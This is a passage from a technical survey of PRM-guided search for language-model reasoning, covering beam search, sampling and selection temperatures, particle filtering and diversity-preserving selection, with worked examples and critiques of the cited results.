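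If the noise in the scores had been independent and equal across steps, success should have kept rising. The scorers' errors must therefore have been shared by similar steps, larger for wrong steps, or consistently in favour of some wrong steps. In a further test, adding randomness to the selection made the search keep a viable candidate more often, which fits this explanation.

This evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger scorers or more training data would help. They also found inconsistent formatting and missing step labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data, which may be why the PRM did worse than the value model. Search with a better PRM might lose far fewer correct paths.

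Coverage matters most when a program can check the answers, as in formal proof or some coding tasks. When a reward model has to choose one answer, extra coverage may add little accuracy, as Brown and colleagues found. A search with lower coverage can therefore return the correct answer more often than one with higher coverage.

### The earlier results on difficulty

The decline in beam search's performance at large budgets first drew attention in 2024, when Snell and colleagues tested it on MATH with PaLM 2-S*, an older Google model. They divided the problems into five groups by estimated difficulty, based on the generator's success rate over 2,048 attempts at each problem.

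Snell and colleagues found that on the two easiest groups of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. Beam search was consistently better on the next two groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest group. Yu and colleagues, however, found the largest losses on hard problems. The two findings are compatible because Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the returned answer. On a hard problem, guidance can make that answer more likely to be correct even if the search finds correct solutions to fewer problems.

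Some of the errors Snell and colleagues found were clearly systematic. The search produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that were only one or two steps long. The PRM evidently scored such text highly, and a stronger search found more of it. Lookahead search, which extends each candidate by a few steps before scoring it, generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, partly because the extra steps used up computation.

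Snell and colleagues proposed choosing the search method based on a problem's estimated difficulty. In some cases this nearly matched or exceeded best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best method also depends on the generator and the PRM. When the method was chosen with these in mind, a generator with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. Beam search's weakness at large budgets therefore depends on the problem, the generator and the PRM.

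### When beam search does scale

Under certain conditions, He and colleagues prove, beam search needs far fewer samples than best-of-N on long solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator proposes the correct step half the time. A complete correct solution appears about once in 1,024 attempts, but a search that selects well at every step needs only a few samples per step. In their analysis, the number of samples beam search needs to keep the correct path grows polynomially with solution length, while the guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially many.

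Their search ranks prefixes by how often the generator produces them and uses a reward model only on the finished solutions. Ordinary beam search of this kind can need a great many samples. If the generator proposes the correct step with probability 1/*C*, there are cases with *C* of at least 50 in which the search loses the correct path at least half the time, even with *C*²/16 samples per prefix. For a step with a probability of 2%, that is about 156 samples. Much as in the noise problem, a few of the thousands of very rare alternatives appear often enough in the sample to crowd out the correct step.

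As a remedy, He and colleagues discard steps that appear in too small a share of the samples. The required number of samples then grows roughly in proportion to *C* instead of *C*². But the guarantee assumes that, at every depth, the generator gives the correct prefix a higher probability than any other prefix of the same length. An unusual correct path breaks this assumption, at least when a more common wrong step competes with it.

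The practical version of the search makes matters worse for such a path by filtering out any step that appears less than 0.3 times as often as the most common one. In the earlier example with 0.8 + 3.1, the common wrong step has a probability of 95%, so the threshold would be about 28%, and the filter would remove the correct step, which has a probability of 5%. He and colleagues also prove that without their assumption, a greedy search can lose the correct path at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it takes.

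The final choice between finished solutions also limits the guarantee. The bound on lost reward includes a term of up to twice the reward model's typical error times the square root of the product of *C* across all steps. In the ten-step example, that square root is 32, so a typical error of 0.01 adds up to 0.64 to the bound, compared with a reward of 1 for a perfect solution. Using more samples or a wider beam does not shrink this term.

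Small errors in step scores can build up in a similar way. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where any sequence without a c is acceptable. Suppose the estimated values are 10% too high whenever the newest letter is a, and exact otherwise. A method that samples letters in proportion to these values chooses a about 52% of the time instead of 50%. After 100 letters, every result is still acceptable, but the repeated error has made the sequence containing only b about 130 times rarer than it should be.

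Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even when every score is exact. In a version of their example with 20 choices between 0 and 1, a solution that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512 whatever follows. A solution that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise. If the generator chooses at random, the exact value of starting with 0 is 1/1,024, half the value of starting with 1. Beam search therefore drops every prefix that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes.

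The value of starting with 0 is correct for a generator that continues at random, but too low for a guided search, which could use later scores to find the right choices. A method that samples each choice in proportion to the generator's probability times the value would start with 0 a third of the time, and would then always earn the full reward.

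## Temperature in generating steps and in choosing among them

A search that always keeps the highest-scoring prefixes can drop the only correct one. The simplest remedy is to add randomness, either when generating steps or when choosing among them, each with its own temperature. The generator's temperature affects whether an unusual step is among the candidates, and the selection temperature affects whether the search keeps that step once the PRM has scored it.

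### The generator's temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. The temperature *T* divides the raw scores before the conversion. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0 the model always writes its most likely token.

In the earlier question about 0.8 + 3.1, we can treat the whole first step as one choice. At *T* = 1, the common step has a probability of 95% and the rare one 5%. At *T* = 1.5, these become 0.95^(2/3) = 0.966 and 0.05^(2/3) = 0.136 before rescaling, so the rare step's probability rises to about 12%. Its chance of appearing at least once in eight samples rises from 34% to 65%.

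In practice the temperature applies to every token, so raising it also makes errors more likely. Suppose the rest of the solution has 200 tokens, and at *T* = 1 each carries a 0.1% risk of a fatal error. The generator then finishes correctly 82% of the time. At *T* = 1.5 the risk per token is almost 1%, and the generator finishes correctly only 14% of the time. The chance that a single attempt takes the rare route and completes it falls from 4.1% to 1.7%, even though the generator is more than twice as likely to take that route. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the least likely options by the largest factor, and many of those options are mistakes. A tree search could limit these errors by using a high temperature only for the first few steps.

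Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this trade-off with four models on questions in coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 solutions per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On almost every question, the model was either always right at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or always wrong at temperature zero, with a success rate that rose to a single peak and then fell towards zero. The running example follows the second pattern, since the generator always takes the common step at temperature zero. The range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak success rate narrowed only slowly as questions got harder.

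Since the best temperature differs between questions, one could spread the samples over several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) did this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* with four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 solutions at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 and a single solution at zero. Coverage averaged 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 solutions at a temperature of 0.6.

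That comparison gives the mixture about 12 times as many samples. A fairer one used the 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 AIME problems from 2025. The researchers excluded correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature then solved no more problems, while mixing temperatures solved two more, a gain of 6.67 percentage points.

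Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures, but their main example is weak evidence for this. The model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be about a 14% chance that all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would fail. With dozens of problems and 12 temperatures, some such gaps will appear by chance. The smooth curves that Orly and colleagues found also suggest that the effect of temperature changes gradually between neighbouring settings.

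The later study found a smaller benefit from mixing temperatures. The best possible mixture did about 10% better than each fixed temperature at some sample sizes, but a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples recovered much of that gain. Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning.

Both studies checked answers automatically and used no PRM, so they show only how temperature changes what the generator produces. A PRM-guided search still has to choose among the extra candidates.

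### The selection temperature

Softmax selection picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/*T*), where *T* is now the selection temperature. (Gibbs sampling in the Markov-chain model of Bu and colleagues used the same kind of exponential weight.) If the only two candidates are a common step scored 0.8 and a rare step scored 0.4, the search picks the rare step 2% of the time at *T* = 0.1 and 40% of the time at *T* = 1. As *T* approaches zero, the search becomes greedy. At very high temperatures, the scores have almost no effect.

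The 40% figure assumes one candidate of each kind. If a sample of eight contains seven copies of the common step and one of the rare step, a single draw at *T* = 1 picks the rare step only 9% of the time. A higher generator temperature helps here too, because it reduces the number of copies of the common step.

Randomness also hurts the search on all the problems where the PRM is right. Suppose that at each of five steps, the better candidate scores 0.8 and the worse one 0.4. The probability that the search makes the right choice all five times is 91% at *T* = 0.1 but only 8% at *T* = 1. A selection temperature high enough to give the rare step a substantial chance of being chosen would make most ordinary solutions fail, unless the search keeps several prefixes or the generator can recover from a poor step.

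Yu and colleagues tested softmax selection in their value-guided search, which kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a selection as successful if at least one of the eight was viable. As a different remedy, they completed each candidate once, scored the finished solution with the value model, and mixed this score with the candidate's original one. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the selection success rate, with DeepSeekMath as the generator.

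| Change to selection | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out of training | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout, equal mix of scores | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rollout score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

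The gains are largest on the unfamiliar problems, where the value model's ranking was least reliable. If scores lie between 0 and 1, then at a temperature of 10 a candidate with the highest possible score is only about 11% more likely to be picked than one with the lowest, so the search chooses almost at random. On the unfamiliar problems, eight candidates chosen this way contained a viable prefix more often than the eight with the highest scores.

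However, the measure favours random choice. If 15% of the candidates are viable, eight random picks include at least one viable candidate about 73% of the time, but most of the eight are bad. The top eight may be near-copies that are all viable or all bad. Yu and colleagues measured individual selections and did not report whether complete searches solved more problems. A search that chose almost at random at every step would be little better than unguided sampling.

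The rollouts helped less than softmax at a temperature of 1 on all four sets, and they take far more compute because the generator must write 64 completions at every step. A single completion is also a noisy measure of a prefix's quality, and the same value model still scores the completions.

### Sharing out continuations with REBASE

REBASE, a tree-search method, uses the softmax formula to divide a fixed budget of continuations among prefixes, without a random draw. Each prefix gets a share proportional to exp(score/*T*), rounded to a whole number, and the generator writes that many next steps from it.

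Suppose the budget is 16 and four prefixes score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. At *T* = 0.2 they receive 9, 3, 3 and 1 continuations. At *T* = 0.1 they receive 12, 2, 2 and 0, so the search prunes the lowest-scoring prefix. REBASE can therefore give most of its budget to the highest-scoring prefix and still give a weaker one a few continuations, whereas beam search would divide the budget equally among the surviving prefixes.

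However, a prefix whose share is less than half a continuation gets none after rounding, and copies of a common step reduce the other prefixes' shares. If seven common prefixes score 0.8 and one rare prefix scores 0.4, the rare one's share at *T* = 0.2 is only 0.3 continuations, so it is always dropped.

### Particle filtering

Particle filtering leaves the survival of each prefix partly to chance. Statisticians developed it for tracking a hidden state, such as the position of a moving object, from noisy measurements. In a reasoning search, each "particle" is a prefix and the PRM's score plays the part of the measurement. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe a cycle of three operations on *N* prefixes:

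1. *Propagate.* The generator adds one step to each prefix.
2. *Weight.* The PRM scores each longer prefix, and the search divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. *Resample.* The search draws *N* prefixes from the current set with replacement, each with probability equal to its weight. A prefix with a high weight may appear several times in the new set, and one with a low weight may vanish.

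The copies then diverge, because the generator samples a different next step for each. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

The danger is that one prefix gets nearly all the weight. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size (ESS), defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The ESS ranges from 1, when one prefix has all the weight, to *N*, when all *N* weights are equal. Giannone and colleagues give the example of four prefixes with weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The squares add up to 0.9222, so the ESS is only 1.08. The probability that all four draws pick the first prefix is 0.96⁴, or about 85%. If that happens at the second step, every finished solution will share the same first two steps.

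A rare prefix can also be lost when the ESS is high. Suppose three prefixes begin with the common step and score 0.8, and one begins with the rare step and scores 0.4. Their weights are 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the ESS is 3.8 out of a possible 4. Four independent draws miss the rare prefix with probability (6/7)⁴, or 54%. With equal weights, the probability would still be 32%.

*Systematic resampling* reduces the role of luck. It makes one random draw and then picks prefixes at evenly spaced points along the cumulative weights, so a prefix with weight *w* receives *N* × *w* copies, rounded up or down. In this example, the risk of losing the rare prefix falls from 54% to 43%, and with equal weights it falls to zero.

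Resampling less often also helps keep the prefixes varied. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a version that resamples only when the effective sample size (ESS) drops below a threshold. It then restores some of the variety lost to copying by using "rejuvenation" moves, which propose changes to the surviving prefixes and accept or reject them at random.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Particle filtering is a type of sequential Monte Carlo method. The basic version above has a flaw that grows with the length of the solution, because it applies the full score again at every step. If one prefix scores 0.8 and another 0.4 for five steps in a row, each round favours the first by two to one. After five rounds, the first is expected to have 32 times as many descendants, although its score is only twice as high.

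Twisted sequential Monte Carlo weights each prefix by the change in its estimated value. The algorithm in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) computes this weight by dividing the new estimate by the previous one. A prefix whose estimate stays at 0.8 gets a factor of 0.8 at the first step and 1 at each later step, so after five steps its advantage over a prefix that stays at 0.4 is still two to one.

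This method can also undo an early mistake. Suppose the common prefix falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when its comparison turns out to be wrong, while the rare one rises from 0.4 to 1. Their factors at that step are 0.125 and 2.5. Multiplying these by the first factors, 0.8 and 0.4, gives 0.1 and 1, so the early scores cancel out. But the correction works only if the rare prefix has survived until then, and with few prefixes it often will not have. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves accuracy guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo under certain conditions, and a fundamental limit that applies to every particle filtering method.

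### Entropic particle filtering

Giannone and colleagues argue that particle filters commit too early because PRMs are overconfident about unfinished solutions. On 128 MATH problems, they took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens and compared PRM scores with success rates estimated by sampling. The Qwen2.5-Math PRM consistently overestimated the success rates, and a weaker PRM based on Llama 3.1 overestimated them more.

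This evidence supports only part of the argument. The Qwen PRM judges whether steps are correct, so a high score for a sound beginning is not necessarily overconfident. Inflated scores also don't cause a collapse by themselves, because a collapse requires large differences between scores. If every prefix scores 0.9 when it deserves 0.5, the weights are still equal. A collapse does harm when the differences are unwarranted. Giannone and colleagues also found higher accuracy when the ESS was higher, but diversity may not be the cause. Most prefixes on an easy problem are good and score alike, so easy problems could produce the same pattern.

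Their method, entropic particle filtering, flattens the weights when one prefix starts to dominate. If *t* is the current step and *L* the total number of steps, the selection temperature is

(*N*/ESS) × (1 − *t*/*L*).

The temperature is the product of two factors. The first grows as the weights become more uneven, and the second shrinks as the solution proceeds. The search raises each weight to the power of 1 divided by this temperature, rescales the weights and resamples systematically. In the example with a dominant weight of 0.96, the temperature a quarter of the way through a solution is 3.69 × 0.75, or about 2.8. This lowers the dominant weight to 0.61, and the other three prefixes together get an average of about 1.5 of the four places, up from 0.16.

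The printed formula does not match the text, in which the process ends at the ordinary weights, a temperature of 1. The formula reaches zero at the last step, which would make the search greedy. The algorithm listing in the appendix corrects this by never letting the temperature fall below 1. The correction makes no difference in the reported experiments, because the method acts only in the first half of a solution and only when the ESS is at most half of *N*. The first factor is then at least 2 and the second at least one half, so the temperature is at least 1 even without the correction.

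In the example with three common prefixes and one rare one, the ESS is 94% of its maximum. This is above the threshold, so entropic particle filtering does nothing, and the rare prefix still faces a 43% risk of being lost. A low-scoring minority of prefixes can therefore disappear gradually, even though the method prevents any one prefix from suddenly taking over.

Look-ahead modulation, an optional addition, has the generator write one more step from each prefix, multiplies the prefix's weight by the PRM's score for that step, and discards the step. If the common prefix scores 0.8 and its next step 0.5, while the rare prefix scores 0.4 and its next step 0.9, the products are 0.40 and 0.36, which are almost equal. This helps when one more step is enough to reveal the mistake.

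### Where entropic particle filtering wins

Giannone and colleagues tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with four small generators, keeping 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 prefixes. They averaged accuracy over these five budgets in several ways, including one weighted toward large budgets and one weighted toward small ones. Each cell below shows accuracy with ordinary particle filtering, then with the entropic version without look-ahead.

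| Generator and test | Weighted to large budgets | Weighted to small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 11.2% → 17.1% | 7.0% → 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 26.1% → 26.2% | 18.1% → 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 7.3% → 10.8% | 2.9% → 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 21.6% → 28.8% | 17.6% → 22.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 14.5% → 14.6% | 9.4% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.5% → 28.8% | 20.5% → 22.0% |
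| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 20.3% → 22.1% | 12.6% → 13.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 19.1% → 23.1% | 19.1% → 18.4% |

In the table, the entropic version's advantage grows with the number of prefixes, although the paper says it shrinks. The entropic version is ahead in all eight comparisons when results are weighted toward large budgets, though twice by less than 0.2 points, and in only four when they are weighted toward small budgets. This makes sense because with two or four prefixes there is little variety to preserve, and each weak prefix the search keeps takes up a large part of the budget.

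The largest gains call for some caution because each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With 32 prefixes, Qwen2.5-7B solved about ten of the 2025 problems with the entropic version and six without it. The entropic results behind the two averages of 28.8% are also identical at all five budgets (20%, 23%, 23%, 26% and 33%), although they come from different generators and different years' problems. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error is at least as likely and would affect one of the two best results.

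On easier problems the differences are smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B on 128-problem samples, the entropic version scored 95.8% on GSM8K, compared with 96.2% for both ordinary particle filtering and beam search. On MATH it scored 71.1% compared with 70.3%, a difference of one problem. The smaller Qwen2.5 generator gained more on MATH, from 60.2% to 66.4%.

The length allowed for solutions also matters. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the entropic version scored 18.9% and ordinary particle filtering 20.0%. With 12,000 tokens, the scores were 38.9% and 26.6%. The same model scored 35.5% with a single long "thinking" path of up to 32,000 tokens, and 41.1% when best-of-N chose among several such paths. Entropic search without long reasoning therefore did about as well as a single long reasoning path, but did not beat best-of-N over several of them.

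Look-ahead raised the large-budget average for both Qwen3 generators on both tests, for example from 23.1% to 27.0% with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025. The search uses look-ahead only when the ESS is low, so it did so in about 10–12% of steps.

These comparisons use the same number of prefixes but not the same computing time. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32 prefixes, the entropic version took 37% longer than ordinary particle filtering and more than twice as long as best-of-N, and look-ahead added another 12%. Changing the weights takes almost no time, so most of the extra time probably comes from the longer solutions the entropic version tends to find.

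### A beam that starts wide

Entropic particle filtering is most random early on, when scores are least informative. *PRM-BAS* applies the same idea without random selection, by narrowing the beam as the search proceeds. It keeps max(12 − *t*, 2) prefixes at step *t*, so the width falls from 12 to 2 over ten steps of 30 tokens each, or about 300 tokens.

Each prefix normally gets one continuation, so the search drops about one prefix per step. This gives a misjudged prefix time to improve its score, but only if its score is not the lowest. The search would drop a rare prefix scored 0.4 before any of eleven common ones scored 0.8.

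On four benchmarks of questions about images, this beam annealing search averaged 62.4% with a 7-billion-parameter generator. Best-of-8 averaged 61.5%, and a greedy search with eight samples per step averaged 61.2%, using a similar amount of computation. The lead is small, and the greedy search did better on questions about charts (89.0% against 86.7%). The comparison does not include a beam of constant width with the same total budget, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from narrowing the beam.

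### How closely to follow the scores

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), Fadeeva, Li and colleagues test how much randomness to use in selection. Their method generates five solutions independently and takes a majority vote. At each step, the generator proposes a continuation, a PRM estimates whether it is correct, and a second model estimates the value of the new prefix. The search multiplies the two estimates, raises the product to a power α, and accepts the continuation with that probability. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it samples one of them, favouring higher scores. At α = 0 the scores have no effect, and a larger α makes selection depend on them more, so 1/α works as a selection temperature.

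The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and logic, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted vote over 25 independent solutions | 59.4% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, 25 prefixes | 57.5% |
| Beam search with both scores, then a vote | 60.8% |
| Random acceptance, α = 1 | 59.5% |
| Random acceptance, α = 5 | 61.9% |
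| Random acceptance, α = 10 | 63.1% |
| Random acceptance, α = 20 | 62.5% |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo did worse than a weighted vote over independent solutions when both generated about 15,000 tokens per problem. At its best setting, random acceptance beat beam search by 2.3 points when both used the same two scores. It was also more robust than beam search when Fadeeva and colleagues added noise to the scores, most clearly on science questions.

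The search did best when it followed the scores fairly closely. If two steps have combined scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the search favours the first by two to one at α = 1, but by about 1,000 to one at α = 10. The most accurate setting would therefore almost never choose the rare step in the running example. It would still choose a step scored 0.78 over one scored 0.80 about 44% of the time, which a greedy search would never do. Part of the advantage over beam search may also come from writing the five solutions independently, so that an early mistake in one is not carried into the others.

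The best value of α is uncertain. In a smaller test on 100-problem samples, accuracy was typically highest at an α of 3 to 5, but the paper recommends 10 to 20 in its discussion of limitations. Coverage was also higher with the looser setting. On 100 olympiad problems, the guided tree search found at least one correct solution for 52 problems with α = 5 and 49 with α = 10, compared with 46 for independent sampling and 43 for beam search guided by step scores. The tree search solved some problems that independent sampling missed, though it generated far more text than five independent solutions would. Beam search missed some problems that independent sampling solved.

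## Selection rules that keep dissimilar partial solutions

Random selection can keep low-scoring prefixes, but it can still fill a beam with rewordings of one idea. If 15 of 16 candidates state the same first step in different words, four picked at random will all state that step 75% of the time. Other selection rules therefore compare the candidates with each other to keep some that differ.

Near-copies are common. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran reward-guided beam search on GSM8K and turned the continuations of each prefix into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Most continuations of the same prefix had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). More similar continuations tended to produce fewer distinct final answers,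 with an average rank correlation of about −0.5. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because all the continuations are about the same easy problem. But *ChainPrune* (2026) also reports that equivalent steps recur across sampled solutions, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, describe searches that expand one high-scoring branch too much and produce minor variants of it.

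### Differences in wording, method and answer

Two prefixes can differ in wording, in method or in the answer they lead to. "Add 0.8 and 3.1" and "the left side comes to 3.9" differ only in wording. In the coin problem, the generating function and the list of cases are different methods that should give the same answer.

Diverse beam search, an older technique for generating text, measures diversity by wording. It divides the beam into groups and lowers a candidate's score for repeating tokens that earlier groups have chosen (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so a group can avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same idea. The method may not even vary the wording much. In a test on ordinary web text, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) found that it had the lowest diversity of all the methods compared, in both tokens and meaning. A related technique, determinantal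 beam search, matched the diversity of random sampling only with a severe loss of quality.

Differences in method are harder to measure. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) measures lexical diversity by counting shared words, and separately uses a language model to judge whether the approaches and mathematical techniques differ. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) removes the final answer from each solution, embeds the remaining reasoning, and calculates an effective number of distinct solutions. Embeddings take little enough compute to use during a search, but they can miss small differences that matter. For example, a correct sum and the same sum with one wrong digit will probably have nearly identical embeddings.

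### Diverse verifier tree search

Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush introduced diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) in December 2024, in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*. They had noticed that when the PRM gave one step a high score, the whole beam collapsed onto that step's descendants. DVTS prevents this by dividing the search into separate subtrees. With a budget of 16 and four candidates per subtree, it works as follows:

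1. The generator samples 16 first steps, and the search divides them into four groups of four.
2. In each group, the search keeps the step with the highest PRM score and drops the other three.
3. From each of the four survivors, the generator samples four next steps, which compete only with each other.
4. The search repeats this greedy choice within each subtree until the solutions are complete.

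DVTS guarantees that the finished solutions come from separately sampled first steps, but it does not measure similarity, so those steps may all express the same idea.

In the original test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model attempted MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search did better at small budgets and DVTS at large ones, where its advantage came from easy and medium problems.

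Later comparisons of DVTS and beam search are mixed. In *Stepwise Reasoning Checkpoint Analysis*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same size of Llama model with two PRMs, and DVTS beat beam search on three of four benchmarks with each PRM. But in *Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), DVTS scored 62.0% and beam search 63.6% on 500 MATH problems at a budget of 256. Huang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that DVTS did slightly better than beam search on MATH and worse on GSM8K.

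The quality of the scorer also matters. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that DVTS generally worked better with a small generator and a large verifier than with a large generator and a small verifier, while beam search worked better with the large generator. A gain from more subtrees may not come from better reasoning. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) attributes such a gain in a small model to fewer formatting errors in the final answers.

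### A rare step inside its own subtree

DVTS can still lose a rare correct step because it chooses greedily within each subtree. In the example with 0.8 + 3.1, the generator produces the rare correct step only 5% of the time and the PRM scores the common one higher, so a subtree keeps the rare step only if all four of its samples are that step. The chance of this happening in at least one of four subtrees is about 25 in a million. With 64 subtrees and a budget of 256, it is still only 0.04%. Bu and colleagues proved that step-by-step selection takes a higher-scoring common step whenever one is in the sample, and this result applies to each subtree separately.

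The rare step survives more often when subtrees are smaller. It survives about 2% of the time with two candidates in each of eight subtrees, and 56% of the time with one candidate in each of 16. But with one candidate per subtree, the search is independent sampling, and the PRM no longer guides the steps.

When scoring errors are random, DVTS is slightly worse than a beam at the first step. In the earlier noise calculation, with one viable prefix among 16, a beam of four lost that prefix 39% of the time. DVTS loses it 45% of the time, because the prefix is compared with only three others but must outscore all of them. DVTS has the advantage at later steps, because a prefix kept in its subtree never has to outscore prefixes from other subtrees, as it would at every step in a beam.

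### Counting near-copies once

In the earlier REBASE example, seven copies of a common step left a rare prefix with no continuations. *Every Rollout Counts* proves more generally that REBASE gives a direction of reasoning a share of the budget that grows with the number of prefixes following it. To correct this, the paper proposes direction-oriented resource allocation (DORA), which divides the budget among directions instead.

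If the seven copies in the example count as one direction, the rare prefix's share of the 16 continuations rises from 0.3 to 1.9, so it receives two. Each of the seven copies also receives two.

DORA identifies copies by the cosine similarity of the prefixes' embeddings and multiplies each prefix's REBASE weight by a measure of its uniqueness. Its proof assumes that prefixes fall into clean groups with equal scores, which real embeddings only approximate. On 500 MATH problems, DORA reached 68.7% with a budget of 64, and REBASE reached 67.4% with a budget of 256. DORA used less than a third of REBASE's computation, including the computation for the embeddings.

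Removing near-copies can also save computation, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) chooses which prefixes to keep by weighing their scores against the memory they need, with an extra term that favors covering semantically different prefixes. Its throughput was 1.4 times that of REBASE, with little loss of accuracy. *Chopping Trees* (2025) merges similar nodes during the search, also to save computation. Huang and colleagues expanded prefixes less when their candidate next steps were alike, which cut the text that DVTS generated on MATH by about 60%. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 59.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

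### Grouping prefixes by the answer they imply

Wang, Zeng and colleagues compare prefixes by the answers they currently imply. After each step, their method interrupts the generator, adds the words "So, the answer is", and records the answer it gives. The search then removes this text and continues from the original prefix. It selects prefixes in four operations:

1. The generator samples a set of candidate steps, and the search obtains an interim answer from each.
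2. The search groups candidates that give the same answer.
3. The PRM scores each candidate, and the search ranks the groups by their combined scores.
4. Starting with the top-ranked group, the search takes the best candidate from each group in turn, and goes round again until the beam is full.

This can keep the rare step in the example with 0.8 + 3.1. Suppose 15 of 16 candidates begin with the common step and imply "no", and one begins with the rare step and implies "yes". A beam of four keeps the best "no", then the only "yes", then two more "no" candidates. The rare step stays in the beam even though its PRM score is half that of the other candidates.

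Grouping prefixes by interim answer may be unreliable early in a solution. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe a case in which the generator gave wrong or incomplete answers after the first two steps, the correct answer after steps three to five, and a wrong one again after an error at step six. If a correct but unfinished prefix implies the common wrong answer, the search puts it in the wrong group, where its low score makes it less likely to be kept. A beam of four can also keep at most four groups, and a group containing only one low-scoring prefix is likely to rank last. Grouping by answer treats two methods that imply the same answer as copies, but this does little harm if the answer is right.

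The table compares the full method with beam search and DVTS, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama generator.

| PRM | Method | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek data | Beam search | 84.8% | 52.0% | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| | DVTS | 83.5% | 52.6% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| | Checkpoints | 85.6% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 20.7% |
| Skywork | Beam search | 85.0% | 63.2% | 26.8% | 23.9% |
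| | DVTS | 84.0% | 64.8% | 29.0% | 25.8% |
| | Checkpoints | 86.0% | 65.2% | 39.7% | 27.8% |

The gains are small except on AIME, and variety accounts for only part of them. The full method also adds every interim answer to the final pool, so it can return a correct answer that later steps replaced. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues gave beam search and DVTS the same larger pool, the accuracy of both methods rose by 3–4%. Grouping without the larger pool still beat both baselines in most settings.

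### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan, whose analysis of noisy scores showed how greedy search loses viable prefixes, propose a rule that considers the whole set of prefixes to keep. Their maximin search chooses the set with the largest value of

total score − *B* × √(sum of similarities).

The sum covers every ordered pair of kept prefixes, so it counts each pair twice and includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1. The constant *B* sets the weight of the similarity penalty. At *B* = 0, the rule is ordinary PRM-guided beam search. If the search keeps only one prefix, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so maximin search cannot improve on a greedy choice.

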